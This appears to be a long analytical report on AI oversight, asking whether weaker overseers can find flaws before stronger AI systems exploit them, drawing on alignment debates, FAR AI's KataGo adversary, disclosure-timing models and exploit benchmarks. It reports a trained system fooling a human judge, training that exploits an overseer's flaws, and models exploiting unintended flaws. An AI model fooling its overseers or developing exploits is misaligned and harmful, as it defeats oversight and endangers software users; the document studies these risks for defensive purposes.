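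Dai doubted that progress would be smooth. Developers who want to stay competitive will adopt better training methods as researchers invent them, and these may not be slow. He argued that people sometimes solve problems in leaps, so algorithms that leap must be possible. For example, he suggested, ordinary gradual training could include a component that predicts where the process is heading and jumps straight there. He also argued that the model and its overseer are both weak early in training, so even a moderately clever training process might outdo them. Hubinger answered that people would have to do most of the work at that stage, with tools good enough to let them understand simple models on their own.

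Even with smooth training, the overseer would still have to recognise an attack as it develops. When Dai asked what looking for attacks would involve, Hubinger said this was the hard part and still a very open question. He agreed that ruling out one class of attack would not be enough. He hoped overseers could avoid listing every class by approving only models they could verify were open to inspection.

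The two men disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind. Hubinger's model learns by copying the answers of a human who has AI help, and oversight is a separate check on it. Dai was much more optimistic about that design, because training then optimizes only against the check. But he believed that Christiano planned to use reinforcement learning for the answers as well, and an evaluator that has to judge all sorts of answers could have many kinds of flaws. Hubinger was more sceptical than Christiano about going beyond imitation. So Dai's objection is strongest for systems that learn from an evaluator's scores.

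In a separate discussion with Dai, Christiano suggested keeping the trained system close to one that imitates people, which limits how far training can go in search of a high score. He thought developers would have to remove the evaluator's flaws anyway, since a competitive system must be able to search through many possible actions for the one that scores best. Dai considered that search less dangerous than the search done by training, because an overseer searching for a particular task can decide how many candidates to consider and avoid those likely to make the evaluator err, whereas designers must set the limits on training in advance for every situation. Christiano mostly hoped that security amplification would solve the problem. Dai had already taken that into account and worried that breaking tasks into small pieces, which is much like programming, would introduce new mistakes.

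### Overseers with flaws of their own

How much Dai's objection matters depends on how often evaluators have flaws that training can reach. FAR AI, a research non-profit, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that evaluators built from machine learning have such flaws by default. Most alignment plans use helper systems of this kind to train or check the main system. FAR AI's best guess was that a moderately well-resourced adversary could exploit any machine-learning system of the time that did a non-trivial task. It knew of no such system that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

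FAR AI's main evidence came from Go, a board game whose best programs are far stronger than any human. Its researchers picked Go because they expected these programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since they are trained solely to beat an opponent. They trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. The overseer's position here is the reverse of the one Yudkowsky feared, because the system with much less training won.

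KataGo can also look ahead through possible moves before it plays, which FAR AI compares to amplifying an overseer. KataGo defeated the first adversary by searching only 32 positions. But a later adversary won 76% of games against KataGo searching 10,000,000 positions, even though about 2,000 are enough to make it strongly superhuman. If overseers behave similarly, giving them more time to think will remove some weaknesses but leave the deepest ones in place.

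The adversary did so well partly because it had trained against KataGo. It won only about 3% of its games against two other strong Go programs that it hadn't trained against. An overseer used only for the final check should therefore be much harder to exploit than one that scores every answer during training. FAR AI's ratings follow this pattern. It rated the risk high for plans that use the helper's verdict as the training signal, and low to medium for tools that developers use only to audit a finished system. But developers are unlikely to scrap an expensive system after one failed audit. They will probably adjust the training and test again, and each new test gives the system another chance to pass by fooling the tool.

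Unlike the frozen Go programs, an overseer that keeps learning during training can be corrected by people when the main system starts to exploit it. FAR AI thought there was still a significant risk that the exploitation would happen faster than the corrections. The main system might also fool the people. In one earlier experiment, a system learned to look as though it had grasped an object when it had not, and a human judge who is fooled in this way has no reason to correct anything.

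FAR AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. These estimates are subjective and based on systems from 2023 and earlier. FAR AI cites cryptography as a hopeful precedent, since codebreakers kept breaking ciphers for decades until designers produced ones that have held up since. If AI follows the same course, later systems may be secure, but developers will have had to train and check the first powerful ones with overseers that were still exploitable.

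## The case that access, incentives and speed decide the order

Optimists and pessimists both argue mainly from searchers' abilities, but many people who work in security put more weight on the circumstances in which searchers work. A capable searcher finds nothing in a program that nobody has asked it to examine, and a correct report protects no one until the maker acts on it. On this view, skill limits which flaws each side can find and exploit. Within those limits, the side that acts first is usually the one with a reason to look, a better view of the system and fewer delays.

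The Log4Shell flaw of 2021, in a logging component used by a vast number of programs, shows how much access and speed matter. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, recount that a researcher reported it privately to Apache, the component's maker, on 24 November, so Apache had a fix ready when it announced the flaw on 9 December. But Apache's developers work in public, and Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, cite reports of small attacks soon after proposed changes to the code appeared on the project's website. The private report gave defenders a head start, but the public changes shortened it because attackers could learn of the flaw from them without having to find it themselves.

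Makers that share a component often agree to an embargo, keeping a flaw secret until each has a fix. Jericho's *Vulnerability embargos are dead* (2026) describes makers that publish their fix before the others are ready, and makers that ship one silently in the belief that nobody will notice, although attackers routinely study updates. Open Source Security's *Vulnerability economics* (2026) points out that a maker may also have a financial reason to deny that a bug is a security flaw. The choices of those who find flaws also affect when exploitation begins. In the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, it began an average of 98 days earlier when someone released exploit code before the fix, and the researchers say they ruled out every other explanation they considered.

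### When attackers speed up

Schneier and the security specialists Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron applied this way of thinking to AI in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025). They argue that an AI agent can help an attacker without being a better hacker than a person. It needs an advantage in only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, and the first three have little to do with how subtle a flaw it can find. They think defenders can no longer safely assume that they will have time to install a fix after a flaw becomes known, or that withholding the details will stop attackers from using it. Attackers might even search for new flaws during a break-in instead of months beforehand.

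They expect defenders to change in four overlapping stages, though they call all four speculation. AI first takes over researchers' routine work, and then companies start searching for flaws continuously. Later, software makers build search and repair into their release process. Finally, organisations fix the software they run without waiting for its maker. Most of the change is in who searches, when, and with what authority to alter the code. The last stage raises questions about whether a customer's fix is correct and who is liable if it breaks the product.

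### Faster search and faster fixes

Lohn and Jackson, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tried to work out which kinds of progress would help which side. In a companion paper that gives the mathematics, Lohn and Jackson write the rate at which a searcher finds new flaws in a program after t weeks as

R = C × t^(−α)

C is the initial rate of finds, and α measures how quickly that rate falls. In this model, a basic fuzzer starts at about 85 finds a week with an α of 3, while the outside researchers in a bug bounty together start at 6 a week with an α of 0.4. Counting from week 1, the fuzzer's total reaches about 43 and practically stops growing. The researchers overtake it after about 16 weeks, and have found roughly 97 flaws after a year and 416 after ten. The two rates come from different programs, and some of the fuzzer's finds are ordinary bugs,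 so the shapes of the curves matter more than the totals.

If α is above 1, the total number of flaws found approaches a limit, and if it is below 1, the total keeps growing for as long as the formula holds. (In Anderson's rule, where the wait for the next failure is proportional to the testing already done, α is exactly 1.) When a searcher can find only a limited number of flaws, making it faster lets the maker find nearly all of them before release. A more inventive searcher keeps finding flaws after millions of people have installed the program, and each time the maker has to fix the flaw before someone exploits it. Lohn and Jackson therefore advised funders to favour tools that search faster over tools that search more creatively.

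That advice is outdated, since Claude Mythos Preview, which found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, looks much more like the inventive searcher than the fuzzer. The formula also counts discoveries without regard to who makes them, but it matters a great deal whether the software's maker or an attacker finds a flaw first.

Their model of the race after disclosure has held up better. It covers the 22% of flaws in their data that became public before a fix existed. For each day, it multiplies the chance that someone has written an exploit by the share of machines still without the fix. About half of flaws have an exploit within 50 days, while the fix takes about 100 days to reach half of machines. The resulting exploitable share peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year. Their formulas give the following figures for day 100.

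| What changes | Share of machines exploitable on day 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% |
| Makers write fixes instantly | 31% |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | 60% |
| Both happen instantly | 50% |
| Users install fixes five times as fast | 10% |
| Attackers write exploits instantly, users install fixes five times as fast | 15% |

If AI made writing exploits and writing patches instant, defenders would be worse off than before, because installing patches is the slowest step and would be no faster. Administrators sensibly delay updates because a bad one can do as much damage as an attack. The table does not include an overseer's skill at finding flaws. Lohn and Jackson describe their models as highly uncertain and chose simple ones so that others could dispute the assumptions, but the ranking of the rows depends mostly on installation being slow.

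### How often defenders would be first by luck

A record of fixes that beat attacks proves little unless we know how often that would happen by chance. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, set out to calculate it. Their model, which CERT/CC has since built into its own documentation, follows six events in the life of a flaw:

- the maker learns of it (V, for vendor)
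- a fix is ready (F)
- users have installed the fix (D, for deployed)
- the public learns of the flaw (P)
- an exploit is public (X)
- attacks occur (A)

Six events can happen in 720 orders, but most of those are impossible or unrealistic. The maker must know of the flaw before it can have a fix, and the fix must exist before anyone installs it, which leaves 120. The model also assumes that makers know whatever the public knows, so if P comes before V, V must follow immediately. A public exploit likewise informs the public, so if X comes before P, P must follow immediately. As CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* shows by listing them all, 70 orders remain. (CVD is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling the maker first and the public later.)

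To represent luck, CERT/CC's *A Random Walk through CVD States* makes every event that the rules allow equally likely to come next. The chance that a fix is ready before attacks is then simple to work out. At the start only V, P, X and A can happen, so an attack comes first with probability 1/4 and the defenders have already lost. In the other three cases the maker learns of the flaw before any attack, either at once or because P or X forces it to. From then on, whenever F is possible A is possible too, and the two are equally likely, so F wins half the time:

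3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, or 37.5%

An overseer needs the fix to be installed, not just ready. Once F has happened, D and A are equally likely to come first, which halves the figure again to 3/16, or about 19%. By the same method, CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* finds that, by luck alone, users would install a fix before the public knew of the flaw less than 4% of the time.

Householder and Spring's measure of skill is how far defenders get from the luck baseline towards perfection:

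skill = (observed share − luck share) / (1 − luck share)

The skill score is 0 for a record no better than luck and 1 for a perfect one. CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* reports the score for 2,694 flaws that Microsoft fixed between March 2017 and May 2020. Microsoft had a fix ready before any known attack for 2,655 of them, or 98.6%, which gives a skill score of 0.977. (The page's overall figure of 0.986 is the raw share, with no correction for luck.) In a second set of 73,474 flaws from many makers, only 1,186 had a public exploit before the flaw was public, for a score of 0.968. The page presents both results as evidence of real skill.

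But the baseline makes defenders look better than they are, because it assumes that every flaw is eventually attacked. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues had themselves found public exploit code for only about 4% of catalogued flaws. If attackers never attack a flaw, its fix counts as having come before the attack, however slow the maker was. CERT/CC's *Benchmarking CVD* acknowledges that few flaws are ever attacked and that the events may not be equally likely, and suggests comparing teams with one another instead of with chance.

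Pauley and colleagues tested the model on 63 flaws that attackers had tried to exploit. The team ran about 300 cloud servers at a time, constantly changing their addresses, and recorded the attacks that arrived between March 2021 and March 2023. They had no dates for the makers' own fixes, so they counted a flaw as fixed when Cisco published a rule that lets a network filter recognise and block the attack, and assumed users installed the rule at once.

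| Order of events | By luck | Microsoft's flaws | The 63 attacked flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker aware before attacks | 75% | not measured | 90% |
| Fix ready before attacks | 37.5% | 98.6% | 56% |
| Fix ready before the public is aware | 11% | 96.9% | 13% |
| Exploit public before attacks | 50% | not measured | 39% |

The skill score for having a fix ready before attacks drops from 0.977 in the first study to 0.29 in the second, partly because the second uses filter rules in place of makers' fixes and partly because it looks beyond a single well-organised company. The second study's sample also leaves out every flaw that defenders handled so well that nobody attacked it. The two studies are therefore biased in opposite directions, but the second is more relevant to an overseer, because an overseer's failures will be among the flaws that someone tries to use.

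The study by Pauley and colleagues also contains the best direct evidence that access affects the order. Cisco released a rule before the public announcement for only eight of the 63 flaws, and its own affiliates had discovered five of those eight. For many of the rest, the rule appeared within ten days of the announcement, which suggests that the rule-writers worked quickly but learned of the flaw when everyone else did. To estimate the effect of advance notice, Pauley and colleagues took every rule released within 30 days of the announcement and moved its date back to the day of the announcement. Without assuming that anyone got better at finding flaws or writing rules, this raised the share of flaws with a rule in place before attacks to 65%.

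### When skill might matter more than institutions

Pessimists can accept all this and reply that it assumes attackers and defenders are roughly equal in capability. Advance notice, embargoes and fast updates all require someone on the defenders' side to have found the flaw. If only the attacker can find it, the maker learns of it from the attack or never, and even an instant fix would not help. An attacker who is merely faster also has a large advantage. If an attack is ten times as likely as any other permitted event at each step, the chance of a fix being ready first falls from the baseline of 3/8 to 3/13 × 1/11, or about 2%. Schneier, Adkins and Evron themselves worry that attacks could exceed defenders' "individual and collective capability to handle" them.

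The attacks that Pauley and colleagues recorded don't look like that. When attackers beat the filter rule, they often did so by only a few days, so earlier notice can change the result. But the attackers of 2021 to 2023 were people with ordinary tools, most of them using flaws that were already public. We can't tell from the record how large a difference in skill would make notice and speed stop mattering.

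Optimists object that AI could become skilled enough to make the institutions unnecessary. If AI removes a flaw before release, nobody has to coordinate its disclosure. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), Schneier allows that code could become "essentially vulnerability-free" if the technology gets really good. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, Timothée Chauvin argues that flaws have stayed plentiful because skilled labour is scarce, so attackers and defenders have each examined only a little of the code. Once AI lets defenders search all of it thoroughly, it should matter much less which parts each side happened to examine. Chauvin still expects a difficult 2026 and 2027, because fixes reach users slowly.

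Schneier thinks new software will favour the defender, but he is less confident about software already in use. Many connected devices have no security team behind them, and some cannot accept updates at all. He is also unsure that AI will repair flaws as easily as it finds them, since a repair has to work with everything around it. A self-repairing network would also need different licence agreements, because makers currently control when their products change. The optimists' objection is therefore strongest for new programs whose makers search them before release and can update them at will. If nobody maintains a pump controller, an overseer could find all its flaws but would have no one to report them to.

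## Is exploiting a flaw harder than finding it?

An early report protects people only if attackers still need time or skill to turn the flaw into an attack. Tests of AI models in 2026 mostly found that exploiting a flaw takes more skill than finding it, at least in heavily defended programs such as browsers. But the stronger models that arrived that spring could exploit some flaws that weaker models could only find. For those flaws, defenders' lead over the strongest system was probably a few months at most.

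### The same Firefox flaws, two models

The closest thing to a direct test began with Anthropic's two-week search of Firefox using Claude Opus 4.6, described in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The model reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. By the time the researchers had checked and filed it, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. It went through nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports, including 22 security flaws. Mozilla rated 14 of those high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025.

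The researchers then gave the model the flaws it had found and asked it to exploit them. To succeed, it had to read and write a file on the target machine, as an attacker would. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits worked only because the test environment lacked the browser's sandbox and some other protections. Ben Asher and colleagues thought this gap between finding and exploiting flaws was unlikely to last very long.

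A month later, on 7 April, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had succeeded at the same task 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, Mythos Preview received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and made five attempts from each group, 250 in all. It had to work out which crashes could be exploited and develop one into an exploit.

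The 72% is therefore the share of Mythos Preview's attempts that succeeded, not the share of flaws it could exploit. Almost every success used the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the model started from. Anthropic repeated the test without those two. The system card shows the results only as charts, but *Firefox 147*, a third-party summary, gives the values.

| Model | Full exploits, all flaws | At least partial control, all flaws | Full exploits, without the top two | At least partial control, without the top two |
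|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |

Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited one. The gap in capability between finding a flaw and exploiting it therefore varied a lot. It was zero for the flaw that Opus 4.6 could already exploit, and Mythos Preview closed it for at least two others. For most of the rest, no model in the test produced a full exploit, and some may not be exploitable at all.

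An average margin would be misleading here, because an attacker can choose the easiest flaw. But when most exploits rely on a few flaws, an overseer who knows which ones to fix first can prevent many of them. Removing two flaws cut Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits by 94%. A weaker model may be able to help identify those flaws. Sonnet 4.6 did better without the top two, and after reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that it had recognised them as the most promising but could not exploit them, and had spent its effort on them instead of on flaws it could exploit.

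### When the model has to do both

In the Firefox test, the models started from known crashes. In another Anthropic test, the model must also find the flaw. The test uses about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing such software. The model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, where programs take in data. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model causes on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control over which instructions the program runs next.

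Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the lowest tier 150 to 175 times, the second tier about 100 times and the third tier once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the two lowest tiers, a little over twice as many as either earlier model, and a handful on the third and fourth. It also took complete control of ten programs that had all their published fixes installed, which neither earlier model did.

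Even so, fewer than 2% of its crashes led to complete control. This could mean that exploiting flaws is hard, or that most of the crashes could never be exploited. Detecting unexploitable crashes early doesn't help an overseer, so the percentage alone doesn't show how much harder dangerous flaws are to exploit than to find.

A later version of the test is more encouraging for overseers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, covers about 830 entry points where earlier work had already found a crash. Opus 5 caused a memory error at 79.4% of them and the more capable Mythos 5 did so at 80%, but Opus 5 built only four complete exploits, while Mythos 5 built 13. Opus 5 was therefore about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws and clearly worse at exploiting them, which is what a slightly weaker overseer needs. However, the two models may have found different flaws,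 and because the test used only entry points with known crashes, it left out places where only a stronger searcher would find anything.

How much harder a flaw is to exploit than to find depends a lot on what the attacker wants. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps different customers' programs apart on a shared cloud computer. A malicious customer could easily use it to crash the shared machine, but Mythos Preview could not turn it into a working exploit that took control. The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that lets someone crash a machine over the network. An attacker who only wants to knock that machine offline needs nothing more than a proof of concept.

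### Where models stop

Most earlier tests counted a crash as success, which hid the difference between triggering a flaw and controlling a machine. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into 16 abilities that a program can check without a human or AI judge. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. For each flaw, the model got the flawed source code, a short description and the fix, which *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls "a roadmap to the bug". The model had three attempts of up to 300 turns, where a turn is a round of thinking followed by one action. V8's own sandbox and other standard protections stayed on.

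The table shows how many of the 41 flaws some of the models took to each stage in the main test.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Partial control inside V8's sandbox | Reached beyond the sandbox | Ran code of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
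| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model reached the flawed code for nearly every flaw, which mostly required reading the fix. Some models rarely got further than triggering the flaw, and others did not get past the sandbox. GPT-5.5 ran code of its choice for one flaw when it used OpenAI's own coding tool instead of the standard set-up. Lee and Brumley doubt that the weaker models simply ran out of turns, because their failed attempts ended with widely varying amounts of the budget left.

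Mythos Preview often needed only more work to turn a trigger into an exploit. In its successful attempts, it gained partial control within about 40 turns and full control between turns 110 and 200. So once a searcher is capable enough to exploit a flaw, an overseer can't count on the exploit taking long to develop.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of targets, with 898 flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It has two hours to run unauthorized code and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An AI judge then checks that it used the intended flaw. The main results come from tests with standard protections off, and the team repeated the successful cases with protections on.

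| Model | Flaws exploited, protections off | Still exploited with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

Protections blocked most of the exploits, so a flaw's margin depends on the system around it as well as on the mistake in the code. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Mythos Preview was still adding successes after two hours, while the weaker model, Opus 4.6, made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Mythos Preview's successes within two hours took an average of 55 minutes, whereas the research institute RAND found that people took a median of 22 days to develop an exploit.

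Comparing ExploitGym with an older benchmark, CyberGym, suggests that triggering a flaw and exploiting it require different levels of skill. In CyberGym, a model gets a rough description of a known flaw and must trigger it. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 67% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 83%, a rise of about a quarter. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had ten times as many successes as Opus 4.6. Epoch AI points out that early comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 relied on benchmarks that both models had nearly mastered, which made it hard to see how much better Mythos Preview was at exploiting flaws.

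Later models have continued to get better at exploiting flaws. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 produced 131 full exploits in 250 attempts, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8 and 221 for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, with more attempts at each flaw than in the original study, Anthropic counted 99 full exploits by Opus 5, two by Opus 4.8 and 132 by Mythos 5. These totals can count the same flaw more than once, so they don't show how many different flaws each model could exploit. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI released only to verified defenders, scored 39.5% on ExploitGym. GPT-5.5 had scored 13% in the study by Wang and colleagues, though the settings may have differed.

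### How many months defenders get

The Firefox test gives a rough estimate of the margin e − d. Opus 4.6 showed that AI could find the flaws by February 2026, and Mythos Preview showed that AI could exploit some of them by April. Both dates are uncertain, so the table gives the interval for different choices of date. Release dates for the older models come from *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026).

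| Count from the release of | To Mythos Preview's announcement, 7 April 2026 | To Opus 5's general release, 24 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 4.4 months | 8.0 months |
| Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 2.0 months | 5.6 months |

The simplest estimate is two months. It would be longer if Opus 4.5 could already have found the same flaws, which is plausible because it came close to solving all of CyberGym in late 2025. It would be shorter if we counted to when Anthropic first had Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had been testing it for about a month before announcing it. An overseer worried about an AI developer's own unreleased systems should use that earlier date.

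Ordinary criminals would reach the exploitation threshold later, because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, expected models of its level to become widely available within six to twelve months. That would give defenders a lead of roughly nine to fifteen months over such attackers, counting from February. Opus 5's general release in July did not necessarily shorten that lead, because Anthropic tested the model with its safeguards off, and the public version has filters meant to block exploit development. In the study by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's default filters stopped all of GPT-5.5's exploit attempts under ordinary prompting. An attacker's exploitation threshold therefore depends partly on how hard it is to bypass such filters or obtain a model without them.

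The test removed the browser's sandbox, so building an attack on a real copy of Firefox would have taken more capability and probably more time, making the lead longer. But the test measured only what AI could do alone. A skilled person who received Opus 4.6's reports in February might have built exploits from them that month, and the lead over that attacker could have been close to zero.

The two-month figure also comes from one browser and one company's models. The lead can't be measured more precisely than the time between model releases. If Anthropic had tested an intermediate model in March, the measured lead might have been one month.

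In the Firefox case, two months was enough time to fix most of the reported problems. Mozilla included the fixes in Firefox 148 and sent it to users by 6 March, a month before Anthropic announced the stronger model. The overseer was using one of the best models available, and Mozilla wanted its reports. If the overseer had been three months behind (g = 3), it would have found the flaws in May, too late even if every user had installed a fix the same day.

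### What the weaker model never found

All of this evidence concerns flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found. The Firefox test measures how long those flaws stayed unexploited, but it can't reveal flaws that Opus 4.6 missed and a stronger model could both find and exploit. A weaker overseer would not detect those flaws before the stronger model could exploit them.

Suppose a program has 100 dangerous flaws and the overseer can find 60 of them, each two months before any attacker can exploit it. A test built from those 60 would show the overseer finding every flaw in time, even though a stronger attacker could be exploiting the other 40. A test built the same way would give the same reassuring result if the overseer could find only ten.

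Opus 4.6 seems to have missed many flaws. Mozilla's later search with Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 more. SecurityWeek notes that the official advisory credited Claude with only three of the more than 40 catalogued flaws in that release, which suggests that many of the 271 were minor. Opus 4.6 might have found some of them if Anthropic had let it search for longer. Only a repeat search of the same code, with the same effort, could show which flaws were beyond its ability and which it had not yet reached.

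ExploitBench and ExploitGym have a related limitation, because they include only flaws that had already been found and fixed. The choice of flaws also affects how hard exploitation appears. With protections on, Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 of 41 V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 17 of 185 in ExploitGym. Mythos Preview had the fix and more attempts in ExploitBench, which must explain part of the difference. ExploitGym also includes many crashes found by automated tools, and Wang and colleagues observed that models exploited those less often than flaws reported by people.

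In some ExploitGym runs, models exploited flaws outside the benchmark's list. Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden text 69 times by using a different flaw from the one it was given, and GPT-5.5 did so 90 times. Usually the model found a more useful flaw near the intended one. Less often, it concluded that the intended flaw was unusable and searched the program for another. The software was out of date, so the models may have seen some of these flaws in training. But when a flaw was new to the model, it found and exploited that flaw within the same two hours, leaving an overseer almost no time to respond.

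### Tests where exploiting looks easier

Agents can also score higher at exploiting flaws than at finding them. In February 2026, OpenAI, Paradigm and OtterSec released EVMbench, which tests agents on 120 flaws from 40 past audits of smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Peng and colleagues report that the best agent detected 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. OpenAI, Paradigm and OtterSec concluded that finding flaws was the main bottleneck.

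Those two percentages measure different things. In the detection task, the agent audits a whole codebase and has to report the flaws that human auditors had listed. It gets no credit for finding others. In the exploitation task, it sends transactions to a local copy of the blockchain and succeeds if the right balances change. The exploitation subset is smaller and may be easier.

BountyBench separates the tasks even more clearly. Lee and Brumley describe it as a set of 40 web-application bounties with distinct tests for detecting, exploiting and patching flaws. In the exploitation task, the agent works on a specific flaw that someone has already disclosed, while in the detection task it has to find one. An agent could therefore do better at exploitation because a person had already found the flaw.

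A searcher working alone has to do both, so its chance of success is

P(unaided exploit) = P(find) × P(exploit, once found)

If EVMbench's detection score of 45.6% and exploitation score of 72.2% applied to the same flaws, an unaided agent would exploit about 33% of them (0.456 × 0.722), fewer than it could detect. The exploitation score would still matter to someone facing attackers who learn of a flaw from a published fix, a leak or a seller, but it does not show that an unaided attacker can exploit flaws it has not found.

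The following table sets out what agents receive in each test.

| Test | What the agent receives | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox test | Crashes that an earlier model found | Choose a flaw and exploit it |
| Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test | An entry point to a program | Find a flaw and exploit it |
| ExploitBench | A description of the flaw and its fix | Exploit that flaw |
| ExploitGym | A description and an input that triggers the flaw | Exploit that flaw |
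| EVMbench, detection | A codebase | Report the flaws that auditors listed |
| EVMbench, exploitation | A running copy of the contracts, with hints in some trials | Take the money |
| BountyBench, exploitation | A specific disclosed flaw | Exploit that flaw |

EVMbench contains evidence that the margin between finding a flaw and exploiting it is narrow. In one experiment, extra context from people raised an agent's exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%. This removed almost nine-tenths of the failures, so most of them had probably happened because the agent hadn't worked out what was wrong. Once it knew, it could nearly always take the money. That makes sense for smart contracts, where an exploit is often a series of ordinary transactions and the attacker has no sandbox to escape. An overseer of such a system should expect little time between the discovery of a flaw and theft.

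Peng and colleagues studied real attacks and reached the opposite conclusion. They collected 22 incidents that happened after the release of every model they tested, so no model could have read about them in training. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws. In the exploitation test, five agents each attempted all 22 attacks, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The test was stricter than EVMbench because agents had to work out the state of the blockchain and obtain the funds for the attack on their own, without hints. Whether finding or exploiting looks harder can therefore depend on how much of the preparation is done for the agent.

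The score of zero also dates from early March. In May, Cheng and colleagues reported results from SCONE-bench, in which a model must find a flaw in a smart contract and then use it to steal simulated funds. The 12 contracts came from attacks reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 when given eight attempts at each. The two tests differ in more than the models used, so this doesn't prove that the same agents would have improved as quickly on the 22 incidents, but it makes the earlier score a poor guide to what later models can do.

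Benchmarks for defenders depend just as much on hints. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) compared recent tests of whether agents can repair flaws, and found that most give the agent a hint, such as a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it or the line where it sits. In their own test, agents get only the code and a description of the threats the system faces. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, found and fixed the planted flaws in 67% of attempts. They also point out that an attacker can confirm that an exploit works by running it, while a repair may block one attack and leave a variant open. An attacker can therefore stop searching once an exploit works, but an overseer can't be sure that it has found everything.

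### Weak ciphers and sudden breaks

Cryptographers have a much longer record of finding weaknesses before anyone could use them. MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short fingerprint. When two different files have the same fingerprint, it is called a collision, and an attacker who can create one may be able to pass off one file as the other. Hans Dobbertin, a cryptographer, reported a weakness in part of MD5 in 1996. A team led by Xiaoyun Wang produced full collisions in 2004, and in 2008 researchers used a collision to forge a certificate that web browsers would trust. For SHA-1, Wang and two colleagues described an attack in 2005 that still required too much computation to carry out, and researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first collision in 2017.

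In both cases, about twelve years passed between the warning and a practical demonstration. The first sign of a weakness in a hash function is often a calculation showing that an attack would take fewer steps than the designers intended. Better methods and cheaper computers then gradually make the attack more practical, and defenders can follow that progress. They seldom get such visible advance warning with software flaws.

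Even twelve years was not enough time for everyone to stop relying on MD5. In 2012, investigators found that the spyware Flame had used an MD5 collision to pass as Microsoft software. Marc Stevens, who had worked on the 2008 forgery, discovered that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack. The public record can therefore show when open research reached each stage, but not whether someone had secretly reached it earlier.

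SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, was broken without any such warning. Its basic design dated from 2011, and it was still a candidate in the US government's search for new standards in July 2022. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered the key for its smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. The weakness and the practical attack became public together, which left no time to respond in between. Most users were safe because SIKE had not yet become a standard.

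In July 2026, Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so the weakness put no users at risk.

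## Do weaker and stronger searchers find the same flaws?

An overseer can fail even when exploits take months to write, because it may never find the flaw that the attacker uses. The evidence suggests that a slightly weaker searcher finds most of the flaws that a stronger one finds, at least if both use similar tools on the same code. But the weaker searcher tends to miss the harder flaws, and searching longer in the same way finds few of them.

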